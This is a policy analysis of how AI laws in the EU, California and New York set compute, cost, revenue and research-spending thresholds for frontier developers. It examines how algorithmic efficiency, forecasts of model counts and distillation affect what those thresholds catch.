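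Whether the drift is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold is meant to catch every model above some level of ability, the drift means it will miss some of them. But the drift is the reason for having a cost test if the aim is to keep the duties on companies with very large budgets. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that SB 1047's dollar figure was a response to critics who expected cheaper compute to bring far more than frontier models under the bill.

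The leading laboratories would probably stay above $100 million in either case. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that training costs have risen dramatically because developers have increased their use of compute faster than its price has fallen. The companies that a fixed cost threshold exempts as prices fall are mostly followers, which can now match the frontier models of a few years earlier for less money. A regulator can safely ignore them only if those older models were not dangerous.

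### What the price of a final run leaves out

The best-known example of a cheap training run comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its technical report on the V3 model, published in December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on roughly 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Many people overlooked DeepSeek's caveat that this figure covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also does not record what DeepSeek paid for chips or staff, because it is calculated from an assumed rental price.

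At the chip speed assumed above, 2.8 million chip-hours amount to about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of New York's compute threshold, so V3 would have been far below both parts of the test. The caveat also matters for larger models, because New York's definition of compute cost covered much the same thing as DeepSeek's figure, which was the cost of one run at a rental price, excluding the research behind it.

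Leaving out research spending can rank developers in the wrong order. Suppose one laboratory spends $400 million on experiments and $90 million on its final run, while another copies published methods and spends $120 million on a single run. Only the second exceeds the $100 million threshold, although the first spent about four times as much in total and holds unpublished methods that a foreign government might want to steal. But the narrow definition is easier to apply, because a developer can add up the hours of one run, whereas it would have to divide the cost of general research among all the models that benefited from it.

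The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page urging Hochul to veto the bill, made nearly the opposite complaint. It claimed that the $100 million accumulated over a company's lifetime and included all its research, so that "every startup will eventually be covered". The page was right that the total had no time limit, but only the compute cost of final training runs for frontier models counted towards it. A start-up that trained ten non-frontier models at $15 million each would have spent $150 million without adding anything to the total.

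A company that repeatedly distilled frontier models did have reason to worry. If it spent $10 million a year on this, and more than $5 million on each model, it would have become a large developer in the eleventh year without ever having had a big budget. The network's objection would be much stronger against a lifetime total of all research spending, which almost any company would exceed if it survived long enough. A yearly test avoids this problem because the count restarts each January.

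### Why New York switched to revenue

The amending bill, S. 8828, replaced the act's original provisions and removed the cost test and the distillation clause. The amended act uses California's definitions almost word for word, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and the coverage of developers who have only begun to train a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two states' scopes as identical apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York, including an exemption for academic research at the state's universities.

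New York's revenue threshold has some consequences that California's lacks. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement that names its main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Other parts of the act became milder. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models is gone, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

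Hochul had a lot of leverage over the wording because a New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced its entire text with California's. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, among other things, but not the cost test.

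Governor Hochul's public reasons had little to do with cost as a measure. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". She also praised the law for creating a "unified benchmark" with California's, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic liked the consistency too. Sharing one test across two large states is valuable because a company needs to work out its status only once, but it would have been just as valuable if California had adopted New York's test.

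Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) includes the case for keeping the cost test. The test would have covered well-funded developers with little revenue and companies in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower, if their training runs were large enough.

Andreessen Horowitz's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* takes the other side, arguing that start-ups with limited resources should not carry the same burdens as wealthy platforms. The firm has an interest in this position because it invests in the kind of company that a revenue test exempts.

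The amendments removed some developers from the group that owes the additional duties and added others. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes them as narrowing the group, and a start-up with a $150 million training run and little revenue does move from the full set of duties to the basic set. But a company with $5 billion in revenue and a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costing $90 million was outside the original test and is a large frontier developer under the new one. If compute keeps getting cheaper, more developers will be in that position. The switch made little difference to coverage of the few companies at the very top, and MultiState concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers.

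### A trigger based on research spending

In July 2025, after New York's bill passed but before it was signed, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed measuring a company's research effort. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the last calendar year, or who plans to spend that much this year. The covered research is work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at about the level of typical human cognition or above. They call the wording illustrative, and a legislature could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute.

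Their main reason is that many of the dangers come from how the company operates and cannot be traced to one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates by size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so drug law can focus on each product.

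They also expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly than training methods. Legislators without technical training can also follow those changes more easily. They count five to ten American firms building frontier systems, so a high threshold would focus a small regulator's attention on those firms and leave start-ups alone. Nobody would have to decide which failed runs belong to which model, or when a modified model becomes a new one. A company above the threshold could report at regular intervals on the capabilities and risks it had found.

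The table applies the tests to four invented developers. It assumes that 10^18 useful operations cost $0.75.

| Developer | June 2025 text | 2026 amendments | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: a run of 2 × 10^26 operations costing $150 million; $20 million in revenue; $600 million a year on AI research | All duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Established company: a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costing $90 million; $5 billion in revenue; $3 billion a year on AI research | No duties | Heavier duties | Covered |
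| Laboratory without a product: largest run so far 5 × 10^25 operations; no revenue; $1.5 billion a year on AI research | No duties | No duties | Covered |
| Distiller: one distilled model costing $6 million; $800 million in revenue; $200 million a year on AI research | No duties | No duties | Not covered |

The spending trigger works best for the laboratory that has no product. It covers spending funded by investors, which a revenue test misses, and spending on experiments, which New York's cost test left out. Because it includes planned spending, it also avoids the revenue test's calendar-year lag.

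### Problems with counting research

The sample definition depends on the aim of the research, which is harder to establish than a number of chip-hours. A company could describe a general model as a customer-service tool. The phrase "foreseeable aim" makes that excuse harder to use, but someone still has to decide what was foreseeable. The definition also doesn't specify whether staff pay, licensed data or safety testing count. If safety testing counts, a company near the threshold could avoid regulation by doing less of it.

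Accounting choices can easily matter more than where the threshold is set. Suppose a company buys $3 billion worth of chips, expects them to last five years and uses them half the time for research and half for serving customers. If it counts the research half when it pays for the chips, it has spent $1.5 billion on research this year and is covered. If it spreads that amount over five years, it spends $300 million a year and is not covered. The word "spent" in the sample wording suggests the first method, but a company would have good reason to argue for the second.

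An outsider would struggle to check either figure. Even when a listed company publishes its total research spending, that total may include research on phones, cars and medicines as well as general AI models. Planned spending exists only in internal budgets, which managers can revise. Outsiders can verify training compute more easily.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider that a developer might divide its research among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. They answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat such companies as one, for example with the common-control tests of banking law, and that with so few firms at the frontier an attempt would be obvious. This is a good answer to deliberate evasion, but genuine conglomerates are harder to handle. Their sample wording has no clause on affiliates. If a legislature added one like California's, a group with ten subsidiaries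 that each spent $110 million on modest general-purpose models would pass $1 billion without building anything near the frontier. If it left the clause out, regulators would have to prove that a split between companies was artificial.

The largest gap in a spending trigger is that it misses frugal laboratories. At the earlier price of $139 million for a run of 10^26 operations, a company spending $900 million a year could pay for six such runs and stay below the threshold. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure does not show how little a laboratory can spend, because it leaves out research, which a spending trigger counts. A frugal laboratory may also start spending more. Fortune (2026) cited reports in May that DeepSeek was seeking up to $7.35 billion, after years in which its founder had refused outside money. If the company planned to spend more than $1 billion of that in one year, the spending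 trigger would apply at once, while a revenue test would not apply until the company had enough sales.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their trigger, aimed at the largest companies, may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They also say they have no "very good answer" for the remaining risks. But they argue that the leading firms would still need rules of their own, because the most advanced systems will pose some dangers that cheaper ones do not.

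Yearly research spending therefore shows how much frontier research a company does better than the cost of one final training run, and shows whether a young laboratory can afford a safety plan better than revenue. For both reasons, there is a good case for using it instead of the $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties, if a legislature can write accounting rules that companies cannot easily manipulate. It would be a poor substitute for the 10^26 compute threshold, which applies at least the basic duties to a laboratory spending $900 million a year as soon as it begins a qualifying run.

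## How do gains in algorithmic efficiency change what a fixed compute threshold catches?

A fixed compute threshold covers different capabilities each year because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. These gains in algorithmic efficiency come from better model designs, training methods and data, while the thresholds of 10^26 operations in California's law and 10^25 in the EU's stay the same.

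If a capability takes C0 operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log10(g) years, which is about 2.1 years at g = 3, 1.3 years at g = 6 and 10 months at g = 16. Published estimates of g range from 3 to 60 (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). Suppose the first model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen takes 10^27 operations to train, which puts its developer well above California's threshold. A second developer could train an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, and so not be covered by the law, about two years later at g = 3 or ten months later at g = 16.

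### Why the estimates differ so much

The lowest of these figures comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered only pre-training from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates the result as a gain of 2.83 times a year, which halves the compute requirement every eight months. The 2024 paper falsely assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. This could have made the estimate much too high or too low, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

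Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, drew on broader evidence. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), into a single capability score for each model. They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k·ln(F) + b

Here k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family isolates k, because the models in each generation shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

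The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on only twelve models. Two of the Llama generations imply gains of 4 and 5 times a year, while the third implies 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. At 1, the threshold would not erode, and at 50, the compute requirement would fall tenfold in seven months.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers catch up with an existing capability. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope implies a 16-fold efficiency gain per year, and a subjectively weighted average implies a nearly 60-fold gain. Catching up can be faster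 than advancing because a follower can distil the leader's models and already knows that the goal is reachable. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate.

The slopes behind the MIRI figures range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter blamed two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok-3, whose developers were widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16. Another worry is that developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. Still, the commenter and the author disagreed less than it first appeared. For the year to September 2026, the commenter forecast a thirteenfold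 fall in the compute needed for one score level, and the author a twentyfold fall.

The 2026 Epoch AI essay's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves about 10-fold a year once post-training is included. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study.

| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | Time for a tenfold fall | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
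| 2024 paper | About 3 | 2.1 years | Pre-training only, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6 (range 1 to 50) | 1.3 years | Leading models, mostly pre-training, distilled models excluded |
| Epoch AI | About 10 (range 2 to 50) | 1 year | Best guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 10 to 7 months | Catching up with an existing capability, 2023 to 2025 |

The catch-up rate matters most for under-inclusion, because a model below the threshold is equally dangerous whether its developer invented a better method or learned from a rival's model. The evidence for this rate is also the noisiest. MIRI's guess is a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A legislature could reasonably plan for a factor of about 10 and check whether its law would still work at 3 or 30.

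### Capable models below the threshold

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, twice the EU's threshold. The model, released in March 2023, scores 21.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the same index and took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, according to figures in the MIRI analysis. DeepSeek's model scored far higher with less than a fifth of the compute, and it falls below even the EU's threshold.

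The DeepSeek model also beat Grok-3, which xAI had released seven months earlier. Grok-3 scored between 45 and 50 and took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, some 120 times as many as the DeepSeek model. California's compute test would cover Grok-3 but not the stronger DeepSeek model.

These comparisons overstate the gain from better training. The index favours recent models because it includes many tasks that nobody was training for in 2023. The DeepSeek score also depends on letting the model reason at length before it answers, which uses compute that the training total leaves out. The estimates generally omit post-training as well. But a regulator cares about what the finished model can do, and V3.2-Exp would stay below both thresholds even if post-training had doubled its total.

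These objections apply less to an older result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with the same training compute. Epoch AI calculates an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year on that test, using GPT models that do not reason at length. Even at that rate, a capability that now takes 10^27 operations to train would take 10^26 within about three and a half years.

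### More models above the threshold

While capable models appear below the threshold, growing budgets push more models over it. Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the largest training run of each future year from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they were from 2010 to 2024, and draws a growing number of models from that distribution. In the central scenario, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year.

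Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start with the world's total AI compute instead. They expect it to grow about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4) and the historical rate (6.3). They assign 40% of total compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute.

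| Models above 10^26 operations | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, central scenario |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | About 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | About 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| End of 2029 | | Over 200 |

In Epoch's alternative scenarios, the number of models above 10^26 by 2030 varies with investment. It is about 60 if spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, and more than 500 if that spending reaches $1 trillion and many companies compete. Kumar and Manning forecast that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306.

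The agreement between the two forecasts is weaker support than it looks, because both extrapolate from the same Epoch database of notable models. Kumar and Manning also report that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% intervals. They fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes those years, so the match is little evidence that it can predict future counts.

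The projections can so far be checked against only a short period of actual counts. Epoch AI's published list, which ends with models from mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that Epoch could not rule out. That is on course for Kumar and Manning's median of 45 by the end of 2025. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the Opus 4 figure of 1.5 × 10^26 speculative. Several others, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Secondary reports from spring 2026 conflict, with one giving 12 models above 10^25 and another more than 30. The total of 12 is hard to reconcile with Epoch's earlier count of 33, unless it uses a narrower definition.

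These totals count models, not regulated companies. California and New York regulate developers, and one developer may train a dozen large models, so the number of companies filing reports will grow more slowly than the number of models. Kumar and Manning add that some of the models will be available only in countries such as China, outside the reach of American and European law. But companies that modify someone else's model may come under the rules without appearing in the forecast.

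It is also unclear how much of this growth is over-inclusion. Epoch expects 10^26 operations to be an average training run for a notable model by 2030. Most of the covered models will then be behind the frontier, which makes them harmless if danger depends on being ahead of all other models. But if danger depends on what a model can do, they may deserve more attention than the first models above the threshold did, because at g = 3 a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 would match one trained with 2.4 × 10^28 operations using 2025 methods.

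### The leaders gain too

The main reply to worries about efficiency is that better methods also help the largest developers. A company with 100 times a rival's compute keeps that advantage when both use the same methods, so the newest capabilities should still appear first in the models trained with the most compute, which the threshold covers.

Leading developers are improving faster than a developer could while staying below a fixed threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at about 5 times a year. If better methods also make compute 3 times as effective each year (g = 3), a leading developer's effective compute grows 15 times a year, while that of a developer on a fixed budget grows 3 times. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the best models have improved by 0.55 units a year, whereas better methods alone would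 add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute. At these rates, leading developers cover the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in about two years, and a developer that always trains just below a fixed threshold would need about three and a half.

Some discoveries may favour large developers even more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which underlies most current language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, but this extrapolates five orders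 of magnitude from small experiments.

Evidence on who can make such discoveries is mixed. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team describes a literature review that found the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. But Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. That study counted the compute behind each original paper and missed much of the later testing at scale. The two findings are compatible if small groups can invent useful methods but large developers are the ones who learn which of them work in the biggest models.

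So the reply is probably right about where new capabilities appear first, with exceptions. About a week after Grok-3 came out, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same band on the index with roughly a thirteenth of the compute. The reply also concerns only the order of events. It means that a government will usually see a dangerous capability first in a model it already regulates, and so have some warning before the capability appears below the threshold. If the first model took ten times the threshold, that warning lasts two years at g = 3 and ten months at g = 16. A government with a reporting law can use that time, for instance to tell hospitals or software companies what to prepare for, but the law will still not cover the later models that reach the capability with compute below the threshold.

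### Updating the number

Legislators could revise the threshold regularly, but correcting the two errors requires opposite revisions. The threshold has to fall as efficiency improves if it is to keep covering the same capability, but it has to rise if it is to stay the same distance from the largest runs. Starting from 10^26, with g = 3 and the largest runs growing fivefold a year, the threshold after three years would have to be 3.7 × 10^24 for the first aim and 1.25 × 10^28 for the second, which is more than 3,000 times as high.

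Proposals differ on whether to lower or raise the threshold. Barnett (2026), writing about a possible ban on training above a threshold, argues that governments must lower it once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Epoch AI concludes from the model counts that regulators will need either more staff or a rising threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, with periodic reviews. The Act allows updates but has no automatic formula for them.

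Raising the threshold would only temporarily limit how many models it catches. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026 and 81 will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. A tenfold increase in the EU's threshold would therefore hold the number of models it catches roughly steady for about two years. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about ninefold at g = 3.

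A threshold lowered to keep pace with efficiency gains would soon cover many more models. Epoch counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations in May 2025. A threshold that started at 10^26 and tracked a fixed capability would fall to that level in about six years at g = 3, or two and a half at g = 16. Barnett warns that compute rules would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

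*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, treated this dilemma as a reason to stop using compute as a trigger for regulating models, but accepted it as a trigger for reporting. The article also compares compute thresholds with the size thresholds in banking law. A size threshold works against banks' general desire to grow, whereas a compute threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because it is a cost.

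The dilemma is less severe for a disclosure law. If the duties are light, a legislature can leave the threshold alone, accept more filings each year and lower it only when tests on the largest models reveal a specific danger. Whether it can act in time depends on g. At g = 16, a yearly review followed by a year of lawmaking would leave the threshold more than 200 times too high to catch models with the capability that prompted the change.

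### A threshold relative to the largest run

The other remedy is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model, and would update that benchmark every three months. They forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals spanning 6 to 35. The strongest argument for a relative threshold is that a regulator could plan its staffing around such a number.

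Such a threshold would reduce legal certainty, because a developer's duties would depend on what its rivals do. Kumar and Manning take GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, as the largest model of 2024, which would have put the threshold at 3.8 × 10^24. Grok-3 would then have raised it twelvefold, to 4.6 × 10^25, at the next quarterly update. A company that began training a model of 3 × 10^25 operations in January 2025 would have expected to be covered, but by the summer it would not have been. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 3.4 × 10^25, was also below the new threshold, although it scored about as well as Grok-3.

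The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. When Epoch estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, the result is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size in the estimate for the largest run would carry over to everyone else's threshold. A law could require developers to report their totals in confidence, but a company near the threshold would then have to trust a number it could not check.

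Legislators could restore much of the certainty by having the regulator publish one number each January and apply to each model the number in force when its training began. New York's abandoned cost test fixed its chip prices in the same way. However, by December the number could be out of date by a factor of about five.

No such adjustment helps with under-inclusion, which a relative threshold makes worse. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and g is 3, the ratio of a relative threshold to the compute needed for any given capability grows 15-fold a year, compared with threefold for a fixed threshold. A relative threshold therefore suits duties meant to give governments early information about the newest systems, such as reporting test results before release. A fixed threshold works better for duties meant to keep a particular capability away from careless people, but it needs to be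 lowered as the compute needed for that capability falls.

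## How does distillation produce capable models below a compute threshold?

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher, so the student gains abilities that took far more compute to create than its own training used. A law that counts only the compute used to train the student can therefore miss a model whose abilities come largely from a training run well above the threshold. Distillation can begin as soon as somebody can query the teacher, whereas efficiency gains take months or years to bring a capability below a fixed threshold.

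### From teacher to student

The developer usually starts with a student model that has already had ordinary pre-training. The developer gives the teacher model a large set of questions or texts, records the outputs, and often discards the bad ones, such as math solutions with the wrong final answer. It then trains the student on the rest until the student produces similar outputs.

Some developers record the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Ordinary training uses only the token that actually comes next. If a sentence reads "The nurse checked the patient's pulse", the student learns to predict "pulse". A teacher might give 40% to "pulse", 30% to "temperature" and 15% to "chart", so the student also learns which other words would have made sense. Ordinary training reduces

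−ln q(w*)

where w* is the actual next token and q(w*) is the student's probability for it. Distillation from probabilities reduces

−Σ p(w) ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and the sum covers every possible token. Each token now carries more information, so the student needs fewer of them to reach a given quality. According to Epoch AI, in an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, an early student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Its training took 3% of the compute that had gone into the teacher.

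Other developers record only the teacher's written answers and train the student on them as on any other text. This saves compute because the student doesn't have to search for solutions. A model that learns to solve hard problems by reinforcement learning may fail many times for each useful success, and every attempt uses compute. The student trains only on the successful solutions, with their working. Anyone who can query the teacher can collect its answers, whereas getting the full probabilities usually requires access to the model itself.

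Synthetic data is a broader term for any training data that a model has produced. It includes a teacher's answers, textbooks that a model has rewritten, and exercises that a model has invented for its own later training. The model that produces the data need not be stronger than the one that learns from it. Epoch AI cites phi-4, a small model whose training material came partly from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Generating that material took compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, an unusually large share. Kimi K2's developers used models to build entire practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

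### Three amounts a regulator could count

A regulator could count the compute used to train the student, to generate the teacher's outputs and to train the teacher. A hypothetical student with 30 billion parameters, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP under the common approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens. Its hypothetical teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token and took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so the teacher uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP for each token it writes or scores.

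In one version of the example, the teacher generates a trillion tokens of answers, and the developer trains the student on the best tenth. Generating all the answers, including the discarded ones, takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. In the other version, the teacher calculates probabilities for all 17 trillion tokens of the student's training text, which takes about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the regulator counts | Student taught from text | Student taught from probabilities |
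|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Student's training and teacher's generation | 5 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Student's training, teacher's generation and teacher's training | 2.05 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

The student is below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26 if the regulator counts only the student's training, but above both if it counts everything. Adding only the teacher's generation puts the student over the EU's threshold when the developer trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, but not when it uses the teacher's text. A rule that counts generation is therefore least effective against distillation from text, the form that outsiders can most easily carry out.

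### What the laws count

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They follow a passage in the AI Act's preamble that lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards the total. In an example from the annex, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100 (European Commission, 2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

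The American texts are much shorter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and any material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* repeats this wording for the amended RAISE Act. Neither text mentions distillation or synthetic data. New York's had a clause on distillation, but the legislature deleted it.

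| Compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | Counted | Counted |
| Teacher's generation of data that is not public | Counted, with discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generation of synthetic data that is public | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Teacher's training | Not counted as such | Not mentioned |

Law firms have read the EU rule differently. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that the original model's compute counts toward a distilled variant's total when a company checks whether the variant is a general-purpose model. The annex is the better guide for the systemic-risk threshold because it expressly excludes the compute used to train parent models in distillation.

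Even the annex does not settle how to count a student made by cutting layers out of the teacher and then training what is left on the teacher's outputs. The annex excludes the compute used to train a distillation parent, but it includes the compute behind any existing weights (trained parameters) that a developer builds into a new model. Under the second rule, the teacher's 2 × 10^26 FLOP counts toward this student but not toward an equally capable student with fresh weights. In California and New York, the cut-down student also looks more like a modification of "a preceding foundation model" than a student with fresh weights does.

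The exclusion for public data may also encourage developers to publish synthetic data to avoid the threshold. The Commission excludes public data because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. But on a plain reading, a developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, including 2 × 10^24 to generate training data, could fall below the threshold by publishing that data. Other developers could then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it either.

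A company that buys answers from someone else's teacher model is supposed to count the compute that produced them. Its estimate should be accurate to within 30%, but it seldom knows how large the teacher is. If it uses the answers to train someone else's open model, it will probably not become the provider of a new model. The Commission's FAQ says this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

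The word "include" in the American laws leaves some room for argument, because a list of what the compute total includes need not be complete. A regulator could claim that, in training the student, a developer "used" the compute that generated the teacher's outputs. The claim that it also used the compute that trained the teacher is weaker, since the teacher would exist anyway. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules and might settle whether the generation compute counts, although the deletion of the distillation clause would be evidence against reading that clause back into the law.

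Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's amended law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models. A company that trains a student does more than that, but it would become a frontier developer only if its own compute passed 10^26 operations. A large laboratory that distils its own teacher is already a frontier developer, but it owes a transparency report only for frontier models. It could therefore probably release a fresh student without a report, even if most of its customers used that student.

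### What developers have achieved

The best-documented student models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek used about 800,000 training examples produced by R1 to fine-tune existing open models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). DeepSeek did not train the students with reinforcement learning.

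DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly by reinforcement learning, without distillation, for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this model solved 47% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, on a single attempt. The distilled model of the same size solved 72.6%, close to the teacher's 79.8%. DeepSeek ran this comparison itself, and a better reinforcement-learning method might have narrowed the gap between the two smaller models.

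*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether a student learns anything new or only becomes more reliable at what it could already do. Each model made many attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. With enough attempts, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved no wider a range of problems than its base model. The distilled 7-billion-parameter student solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. This suggests that the student had learned ways of solving problems that its base model lacked, though the distillation result comes from only one student.

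If each of the 800,000 samples had 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on all of them twice, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student would have taken about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Alibaba reported training the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model of this size. On these assumptions, the distillation step added less than 0.05% to the total compute.

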